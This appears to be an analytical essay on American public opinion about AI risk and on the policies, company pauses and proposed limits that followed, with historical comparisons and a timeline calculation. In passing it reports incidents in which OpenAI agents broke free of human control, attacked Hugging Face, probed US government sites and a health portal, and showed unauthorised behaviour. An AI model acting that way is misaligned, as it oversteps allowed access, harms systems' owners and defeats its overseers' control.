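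Experts disagreed from the start about the first case, reported in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026). Nate Soares called it a warning shot, and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio called it a wake-up call. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out that the skills that let a model attack computers also help it defend them. He added that OpenAI needed to raise money, and that investors take stories about dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful.

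### What polls found afterwards

Four national polls, each asking about something different, came out in the weeks around the end of September. They were CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026); YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), run with *The Economist*; Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); and a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, described in Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

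| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most worried that this will happen |
| YouGov | How serious AI's risks are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans |
| AP-NORC | The speed of AI's development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| Quinnipiac University | Whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

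Quinnipiac's total of 73% came from a question about what AI "could potentially" do, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be very concerned. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, written for the magazine *The Argument*, Jain (2026) describes a June poll in which only 27% of registered voters thought extinction was likely. Even if all of them would have told Quinnipiac that they were concerned, they would make up little more than a third of its 73%.

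Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Even after two months of news about autonomous agents, 52% chose humans and 33% chose autonomous agents. If public alarm is mainly about misuse, people might be satisfied with rules about who can use AI, which would do little to control a superintelligence.

It is hard to tell from these polls whether the incidents made people more worried. The AP-NORC figure of 64% in September is close to the 63% that Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found in February, five months before the first disclosure. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. Excluding the 16% of Pew respondents who were not sure, the share saying "too quickly" in February was 75%, which would make September's 64% a fall. The different answer options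 more likely explain that gap, so these polls don't establish a trend in either direction.

Quinnipiac provides the clearest comparison because it asked the same question before and after the disclosures. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. But the incidents did not affect most people's daily lives, so the question might have missed a growing fear of what AI could do later.

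Only one of the before-and-after comparisons, the Observatory's survey, shows a clear rise. The incidents may have made more people think of AI as a possible catastrophe, while those who already disliked or distrusted it continued to do so. This would fit all the results, but a survey of 300 people is weak evidence for it.

### How wording changes the answer

Small differences in wording can move results by more than three years of events did. Rethink Priorities deliberately repeated several polls from early 2023 with other wording, and the 2025 and 2026 polls offer another example:

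| Subject | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | At least somewhat likely, with no time limit: 44% | At least moderately likely within 50 years: 22%; within 10 years: 9% |
| Good and harm from AI | More good than harm, after a description of AI as computers that "can think for themselves": 9% | More good than harm, without that description: 48% |
| Stopping development | Support for an immediate pause until safety is proven: just under two-thirds | Preference for stopping until safety can be evaluated, among four options: 30% |

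The 44% in the first row comes from YouGov, and the 9% in the second comes from Monmouth University. The other version in each row is from Rethink Priorities. The two polls in the second row described AI differently and also offered different answer choices, and 46% of Monmouth's respondents expected equal amounts of good and harm.

The third row compares a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, with Quinnipiac's from September 2026. In the Quinnipiac poll, another 47% preferred a slowdown. People who would accept a pause when offered nothing milder seem to choose a slowdown when they can. CBS News similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Citing the Institute's result as support for a ban, or Quinnipiac's as rejection of one, reads too much into the wording.

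Comparing polls across time is just as risky. In April 2023, a YouGov poll found 46% of Americans at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Quinnipiac's figure in 2026 was 73%, so there probably was a large increase. But Quinnipiac asked about AI threatening human survival, which is a weaker outcome than ending the human race, so the increase could be considerably smaller than 27 points. Polls also sample different groups. Jain's covers registered voters, Pew's covers all adults, and the Observatory's covers people on Prolific.

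People polled about superintelligence may never have thought about it before. A late-September survey by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of the 1,000 registered voters surveyed opposed building it, and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. Some of them presumably formed this opinion while reading the question. Rethink Priorities calls such answers "pseudo-opinions", and they could change quickly once politicians begin to argue about the subject.

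### A gap between the parties

Democrats and Republicans used to give similar answers about AI. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found that support for a pause in AI research did not vary with political identity, and that slightly more Republicans than Democrats (6% versus 3%) picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. As late as around the start of June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly.

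By the end of September, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was moving too fast, according to the AP-NORC poll. The gap between the parties had grown from 5 points to about 25. In YouGov's September poll, the parties differed by 24 points in the share who called AI's risks very serious. Because the earlier and later figures on speed come from different pollsters, some of the change may be due to differences in method, but it is too large to dismiss. If Democrats became more worried while Republicans became less so, that would explain why the national figure for "too fast" did not rise.

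One plausible cause of the partisan split is Donald Trump, who has argued against slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage. Republican voters may be following him, as voters in both parties followed their leaders on climate change. Still, most Republicans and most Democrats told AP-NORC that the government should make keeping AI under human control a priority. They differ more on how fast AI should be developed and on competition with China. Neither party has yet won broad trust on AI, and about four in ten Americans trust neither.

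### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

Every month Gallup (2026) asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list. From January to July 2026, the advancement of computers or technology never accounted for more than 1% of answers. In July, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 28% named an economic problem and 12% named immigration. Only 1% named unemployment, so AI would still have been a tiny share of answers even if all of them had been thinking of automation.

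Gallup finished its July interviews on the 19th, two days before OpenAI's disclosure, so these numbers don't measure the effect of the incidents. They show that AI had not become a leading issue after three and a half years of chatbots, open letters and high levels of stated concern.

Jain's poll shows the same thing within individual voters. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't prioritise AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly a third of those who prioritised AI thought extinction likely, barely more than the 27% among voters in general. This calculation relies on rounded figures and on only about 180 people who prioritised AI, but it suggests that most voters who care about AI as a political issue have something other than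 extinction in mind.

It seems strange to expect the end of humanity but rank it below grocery prices as a concern. Some respondents may not believe what they told the pollster. Others may think of extinction as distant, since Jain's figure, unlike Rethink Priorities', has no time frame. Some may feel that nothing they do will matter. A truck driver who talked to Ortutay and Sanders about the *Terminator* films said he couldn't control what happened to AI and was mainly worried about losing his job.

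A Rethink Priorities survey in April 2023, shortly after an open letter calling for a pause in AI development made headlines, found that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were more likely to worry, and this expectation predicted worry better than a belief in extinction from AI did.

The same survey gives a partial test of Yudkowsky's idea that people hide their fears because everyone else looks calm. Respondents guessed how many Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. Their average guess was 18%, double the 9% who said so themselves. If people had felt alone in their worry, they should have guessed too low. Rethink Priorities notes that some respondents might have understated their own fears, which would put the true share above 9%, but the survey found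 no sign that a large majority was hiding its alarm.

AI played a part in the midterm elections of November 2026, mostly because of data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that majorities of voters opposed building one in their own community. In Ohio, where data centres were a campaign issue, voters who opposed them backed the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won the Senate race (CBS News, 2026). That does not show that data centres decided the result, because Brown also led among independents and people who thought the economy was doing badly, and many voters probably belonged to all three groups.

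Economic issues were voters' greatest concern nationally, according to NBC exit polls reported in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026). Exit polls usually offer a short list of issues, so they can miss a smaller one, but they would be unlikely to miss an issue that dominated the election. A new member of Congress could reasonably conclude from the result that voters want protection from data centres and high prices, but learn little about their views on superintelligence.

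### Officials and researchers

Politicians can act on their own worries even when voters do not press them. The best evidence on how officials' views changed comes from surveys of local officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 504 in May and June 2023.

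| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Think government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who think so | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who think so | 75% | 84% |
| Expect AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Expect it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is about three times its margin of error. Support rose most among Republicans, which narrowed the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16. This narrowing came before Trump's return to office, and the opposite seems to have happened among the public in 2026. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people take their views on polarised issues from politicians in their own party, so the direction Republican officials have moved since 2023 could matter a great deal.

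The officials mostly feared familiar problems, such as more surveillance (expected by 83%) and more misinformation (69%). More than half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Their alarm might lead them to support a state privacy law, but it is less likely to lead them to demand a halt to frontier development, which county officials have no power to order.

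People who build AI have become more willing to ask for help in slowing it down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories include Thinking Machines chief scientist John Schulman, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. They warn that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down.

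Signing this statement is a smaller step than calling for a slowdown, because it only supports having the option to slow down. An employee who thinks nobody should use that option yet could still sign sincerely. The signatories were also self-selected, and the statement doesn't include a count of the colleagues who declined. But they know the technology well and had money at stake, so their concern is harder to dismiss than that of people who have just read an alarming headline.

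A survey from the autumn of 2026 went further, with more than half of the AI researchers who took part favouring slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). As with the AI Impacts surveys, researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to respond. "Slowing or stopping" also covers both people who want a permanent ban and people who want a small, temporary slowdown. Still, the result makes it harder to say that only a few campaigners outside the field want restraint.

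### What caused the rise

ChatGPT, released at the end of November 2022, is the most likely main cause of the jump in concern in 2023. Concern rose at about the same time in Pew's surveys, among local officials, in Britain and in other countries. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) cites an international Ipsos survey in which 52% of people felt nervous about AI products in 2023, 13 points more than in 2022. Pew's American figure rose by 14 points. Increases of almost the same size in so many places suggest that the cause was a product people everywhere could try for themselves.

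The effects of the two open letters of 2023 are harder to separate from the effect of ChatGPT. The first letter, in March, called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and the second, at the end of May, was the statement on extinction. The Observatory's surveys help separate the effects because they fall between these events. Awareness was 7% in December 2022, after ChatGPT's release, and 12% in April 2023, soon after the pause letter. Over the next year, which included the extinction statement, it rose by only 3 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

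The timing is consistent with the pause letter having some influence, but it suggests that the extinction statement had no large, lasting effect on unprompted awareness. The statement could have had a small effect, since the true rise that year may have been as much as 8 points. The letters may also have influenced mainly politicians and journalists, and few people would have reported on them if ChatGPT had not just made AI famous. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments showed that headlines about extinction can change people's beliefs about AI, but each experiment lasted only a few minutes, so they don't show whether the change persists.

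Fear for jobs explains much of the dislike of AI but probably little of the rise in awareness of AI as an extinction risk. TechSpot (2026) reports from Pew's June survey that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 70% expected fewer jobs. This fear was already widespread before 2026. CBS News (2026) found in May that a majority expected AI to take jobs, as a majority had throughout the previous year. People who worry about being replaced at work have no obvious reason to name AI as a possible cause of human extinction. But people who think about AI more often, for whatever reason, may also think of it more readily when a pollster asks about extinction.

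The incidents of summer 2026 probably contributed to the latest rise in awareness. The Observatory suggests both the incidents and the faster progress of AI as causes, but its surveys cannot separate the two. The previous survey was in December 2025, seven months before OpenAI's disclosure, so some or even all of the ten-point rise could have happened before anyone heard about the Hugging Face incident. There was other unsettling news in those months, including Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos because of its hacking ability. The incidents could not have caused the nine-point rise before December 2025.

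If this account is right, the public has responded much more to what AI can do than to warnings about what it might do. Worry that follows capability will tend to arrive late, which is a problem for people who hope to raise the alarm well ahead of the danger. But awareness more than doubled between April 2024 and the summer of 2026, when superhuman AI still did not exist, so at least some of the public can become alarmed in advance.

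### Outside the United States and Britain

*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked. Another Pew survey, in 37 countries, found a mixture of concern and excitement. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and economic inequality.

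Ipsos also found that people in several Western countries that had been among the least positive about AI in 2022, including Germany, Canada and the United States, were more likely to acknowledge its benefits a year later, even as nervousness grew worldwide. These results suggest that exposure to AI can make people more aware of its benefits as well as more afraid of it.

These international surveys concern jobs, daily life and products, so they cannot show whether awareness of extinction risk has risen in France or India as it has in the United States. Other governments did take notice of the incidents. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the intrusion into the health statistics portal himself and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. Public opinion in China would matter more to an international slowdown than opinion in Australia. China's leader, Xi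 Jinping, warned in July 2026 that people must keep AI from evading human control, but his speech is poor evidence of what the Chinese public thinks.

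## Whether public concern has produced safeguards or delay

Since 2023, public concern about AI has helped produce some safeguards but has hardly slowed the technology. Governments were most willing to act in the year after ChatGPT came out. In 2026, AI companies began to hold back some of their work, but their leaders mostly cited what their models had done rather than public opinion.

### How concern becomes policy

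The "issue-attention cycle", which the economist Anthony Downs described in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), helps to explain this record. At first a problem worries specialists but few other people. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can solve the problem if it tries. Later they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Interest fades, and another issue takes its place. Downs thought that the agencies and programmes created during the alarm often outlast it.

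In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon studied how issues reach the top of the American government's agenda. He described three largely separate streams: problems that officials have noticed, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections and the national mood. A "policy window" opens when an event gives advocates a chance to bring all three together. It usually closes soon, which leaves little time to invent a policy. Milton Friedman's advice to have a plan ready before a crisis rests on the same observation.

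These ideas suggest that alarm raised ten years before superhuman AI would probably fade before the AI arrived. Early alarm could still be worthwhile if it left behind a law, an institute or a group of trained people.

Concern may also have no effect. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared public opinion with government decisions on 1,779 policy questions. After accounting for the views of richer Americans and interest groups, it found that the average citizen's views had almost no independent influence. Average citizens still often got what they wanted, because richer people wanted it too. Many of the questions were also obscure, and politicians have more reason to listen when they could lose an election over an issue. AI safety is not yet such an issue. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes most state regulation of AI, has raised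 $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

### From the pause letter to Bletchley

An open letter in March 2023 asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies did, so the letter caused no delay. Elon Musk, who signed it, launched his own AI company that July. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower progress now but says the idea made little sense in 2023.

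The extinction statement that followed in May was a single sentence and proposed no policy. Writing in Undark, the law professor Ryan Calo predicted that any response would consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic computer science labs. Governments and companies in fact did more than that:

| Measure | What it added | What became of it | Was public concern a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
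| Britain's AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Government staff who test powerful models, sometimes before release | Still operating, as the AI Security Institute | Yes, in part |
| President Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Companies had to tell the government about their largest training runs and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Possibly, but Biden's own worries are better documented |
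| Company safety frameworks, from September 2023 | Written thresholds at which a company should take extra precautions | Still in use, but companies can rewrite them | Only indirectly |
| The European Union's AI Act, in force from August 2024 | A legal duty to assess and reduce risks from the most capable general-purpose models | This duty began in August 2025, but lawmakers later delayed and weakened other parts | Not originally, since the first draft dates from 2021 |
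| California's SB-53, signed in September 2025 | Published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 | Not clearly |

All five added safeguards. No company is known to have postponed a major training run because of any of them.

The link to public concern is clearest in Britain. After the extinction statement, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that such reports would worry people and that he wanted to reassure them the government was looking at the issue carefully. Eight days after the statement, he announced an international summit on AI safety. But the government had already promised £100 million in April for the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, and had met the heads of the leading AI companies before the statement. Public alarm probably sped up a plan that officials and specialists had already begun.

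At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration accepting that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration created no limits or inspections, so it was neither a safeguard nor a delay. However, the British government also asked AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, which pushed them towards formal frameworks. Specialists in testing AI had already worked out much of the content of these frameworks. This fits Kingdon's account, since politicians who wanted to be seen to act found a proposal ready.

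Alarm among decision-makers may have mattered more than alarm among voters. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is an AI.

### What survived the loss of momentum

Political interest in AI safety fell over the next two years. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB-1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit of February 2025, where much of the discussion was about investment. Both governments also removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

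Downs's cycle only partly explains this. In his account the public loses interest, but Americans were about as concerned about AI in 2025 as they had been in 2023. Few had ever treated it as a leading political issue, so politicians could turn to economic growth and competition with China without losing many votes. Another difference is that AI kept improving, which gave people new reasons to worry.

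His prediction about institutions was more accurate. Britain's institute outlasted the government that founded it, and experts still produce the international safety report that governments commissioned at Bletchley. Biden's executive order did not last, because a new president could cancel it with a signature. Early alarm is more likely to be useful years later if it produces a law or an established organisation, since these are harder to remove than an executive order or a voluntary promise.

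After vetoing SB-1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report helped shape the milder SB-53, which he signed a year later. New York passed a similar law that December. Both laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, and neither requires them to get permission before training a more powerful model.

Congress nearly blocked such laws through a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. Opponents talked more about child safety, artists' rights and the powers of the states than about extinction. Concern about present harms therefore helped leave California free to pass a law on catastrophic ones. Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December, but it did not repeal them.

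### Safety research and AI spending

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that the number of people working full-time on AI safety grew from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. The number doing technical research grew from about 300 to about 600.

Spending on AI grew about as fast. The combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose about 2.7-fold, from roughly $150 billion in 2022 to roughly $410 billion in 2025. The comparison is crude because it sets a number of people against a sum of money, some of which went on warehouses and ordinary computing. It also understates the growth of AI, since a dollar bought much more computing power in 2025 than in 2022. Still, there is no sign that safety research was catching up.

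The safety field may since have fallen further behind. The technology site Tom's Hardware reported that the same four companies would spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before. The safety field would have needed to add about 850 people in one year to grow at that rate.

Public concern is only one possible reason for the growth in staff. Open Philanthropy began paying for safety research in the mid-2010s, long before most voters had heard of the field, and AI companies hire safety researchers partly because their products need to work properly. Britain's institute is the best example of research money that followed public alarm.

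### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 led OpenAI to stop work on its most advanced models, which the letters of 2023 had not persuaded any company to do. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the first halt, which followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped again in late September, after the incidents on US government websites. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company said it would resume only when it was confident of having additional safeguards, and that it expected to need further pauses.

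Days later OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's own researchers had raised concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

These decisions caused delay at only one company. OpenAI later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which implies that its rivals gained ground. If they did, the pause slowed OpenAI more than frontier AI development as a whole.

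The evidence that public concern caused the pauses is mixed. Condon describes pressure on AI companies from lawmakers and technical experts. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) also cites resignations, viral warnings from former researchers and growing public unease as background. Sam Altman had raised the possibility of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting earlier that month. But Siddiqui reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing a training run can free up chips for customers, so safety may not have been the only reason to pause.

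The incidents themselves are the simplest explanation. A company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop them, even without public concern. That concern may have made it harder for OpenAI to carry on as before, but nobody has shown that the company would otherwise have done so.

### Washington's response

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would cause by far the largest delay of any American proposal. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules and begun reviewing models. People who broke the rules would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty."

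Their broad definition of superintelligence covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks, and systems that developers could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might argue that some existing models already qualify. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what most campaigners fear.

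Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill has not passed, so it has neither added a safeguard nor caused a delay. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse, though its sponsors can reintroduce it. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Their endorsements are stronger evidence of concern within the industry than of pressure from voters.

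President Trump chose a voluntary agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Dario Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

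The accord could become a modest safeguard if companies carry it out. It does not call for any delay, and days earlier Trump had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president welcomed working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The administration has left open the possibility of turning the commitments into law, but a month after the summit Mousicos reported that Congress had passed no federal AI law.

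Public concern appears among the reasons for the accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, speaking at the White House, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. A company that wants to reassure the public can adopt better controls, but it can also just publicise the controls it already has, so concern can lead to reassurance without further restraint.

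The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has more legal force. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs its models. So far the FTC has announced no new requirement or delay. The safety incidents are more likely than public opinion to have prompted the inquiry, since the FTC is asking about them directly.

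Trump also agreed with Xi Jinping in September to share information about AI dangers, and the two governments took steps to set up a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline could help in an emergency, but it would not prevent one.

### Proposals to limit the pace

In September Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. Recursive self-improvement was making AI advance drastically faster, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He proposed three steps:

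1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. This is a safeguard because it lets outsiders check whether a company follows its own rules. It built on existing expertise, since METR had been studying AI systems from before the letters of 2023. The other two steps depend on people outside Anthropic. Amodei has also proposed laws including "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, but he still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

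On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They would measure a model's capability by its perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal adds no safeguard or delay until someone settles these questions.

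Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published figures that companies usually keep secret and offered to work on shared measures, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which perplexity does not measure. His reply made it easier to compare the two companies, but it did not commit either of them to a limit.

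Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much this loophole matters by comparing the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this result applies to the models of leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If it does, a cap on perplexity would make further progress take at most about 1.9 times as long (1 ÷ 0.52), and probably less, because companies would put more effort into the methods the cap left open.

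Any such agreement also carries a legal risk. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. The suit could discourage the coordination that a delay would require. If companies cannot agree on limits without legal risk, they need the government's help, but the current government does not want to slow down.

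Anthropic and OpenAI had worried about these dangers for years, and the change in 2026 came after their models became more capable and harder to control. Neither Amodei's two reasons nor the published case for OpenAI's limits rests mainly on public opinion. Public alarm may have made the proposals easier to announce, and it would matter more if governments had to turn them into law.

### Delay caused by opposition to data centres

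The public has caused much clearer delays by opposing data centres. Local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. More than 800 community groups across the United States now campaign against data centres. Their members often attend planning meetings, where a few hundred people can change the outcome.

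These figures overstate the effect on AI because developers count the full cost of projects that would take years to build, and they can often move a rejected data centre to another town. But if enough towns refused data centres, the shortage of computing power would slow AI development.

Most of these groups object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise. Their success suggests that concern causes delay when it is local and a public body can reject the project. Their opposition has not made the models in the remaining data centres safer.

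### Three earlier technologies

**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. Researchers largely complied. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment rules matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the dangers did not appear.

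The debate over recombinant DNA research in the 1970s is a good example of early alarm producing both a short delay and a lasting safeguard. But the alarm began among scientists, and wider public concern came later, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some of the research for several months in 1976. Congress then considered more than a dozen bills and passed none.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* resemble the biologists of 1974, but they have less control over their field. Most of the biologists worked at universities and depended on government grants, so the government could enforce rules by withholding money. They also faced little commercial pressure to continue their research. AI companies pay for their own research, and a company that stops could lose billions of dollars to its rivals.

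**Nuclear power.** The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 killed nobody but frightened millions. American regulators stopped granting new operating licences for about a year and tightened the rules on training and control rooms. The industry set up its own inspection body. Regulators did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island clearly produced safeguards, but it is harder to say how much of the later delay it caused. American utilities had ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978. Construction had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Public alarm probably hastened the decline of an industry that was already losing customers. AI companies, by contrast, have seen their revenue grow faster than forecasters expected.

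Nuclear power was also easier to regulate than AI. A reactor takes years to build in a fixed place and cannot operate without a licence. Data centres share some of these features, which is one reason local campaigns against them can work. But a trained model is software, so its developer can run it in another state or country.

**Genetically modified crops.** European consumers turned against genetically modified food in the late 1990s, although no one had shown that it harmed anybody. The first large imports had arrived in 1996, the year the British government admitted that people had probably died from eating beef infected with mad cow disease. Many Europeans no longer trusted official assurances about food. Campaign groups had opposed genetic engineering since the 1980s and were ready to use this opportunity, much as Kingdon's theory would predict. Supermarkets removed modified ingredients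 from their products, and the European Union approved no new modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. It also introduced strict rules on labelling and tracing. Few European farmers grow modified crops today.

Of the three cases, this is the strongest evidence that the public can impose a long delay without a disaster. But farmers elsewhere kept planting modified crops, and the area planted worldwide rose from under 2 million hectares in 1996 to about 190 million in 2019.

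European shoppers gave up little by refusing genetically modified food, because it was rarely cheaper or better than other food. People who refuse to use AI may lose a tool that helps them at work, and governments that refuse it may worry about falling behind militarily. A European country could also keep modified crops out of its own fields whatever American farmers planted, but declining to build a superintelligence would not protect it from one that escaped human control in the United States or China.

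## What extra time is worth under short and long timelines

How much early alarm can achieve depends partly on when superhuman AI arrives. If it is decades away, starting work on safeguards five years sooner makes it modestly more likely that they will be ready. If it is a year away, an earlier start gains very little, and most of the useful time has to come from delaying its arrival.

### A worked example

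The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses the quartiles from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

Suppose that safeguards take 12 years to develop and give no protection until they are finished. If work starts in 2027, they will be ready in 2039, with a 20% chance that AGI arrives first. If work starts in 2032, they will be ready in 2044. Assuming the 20 percentage points of probability between 2039 and 2050 are spread evenly over those eleven years, the chance that AGI arrives first rises to about 20 + (5/11 × 20) = 29%. Starting five years earlier therefore reduces the chance of being too late by about nine percentage points.

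The 12 years is a guess, so the table also includes other lengths. LEAP's quartiles don't show how the chance of AGI changes before 2039, so the table is calculated as if it rises evenly from zero in 2027 until then.

| Time needed for safeguards | Chance of being too late, starting in 2027 | Starting in 2032 | Value of the head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5% | 13% | 8 points |
| 12 years | 20% | 29% | 9 points |
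| 20 years | 35% | 43% | 8 points |
| 30 years | 49% | 56% | 7 points |

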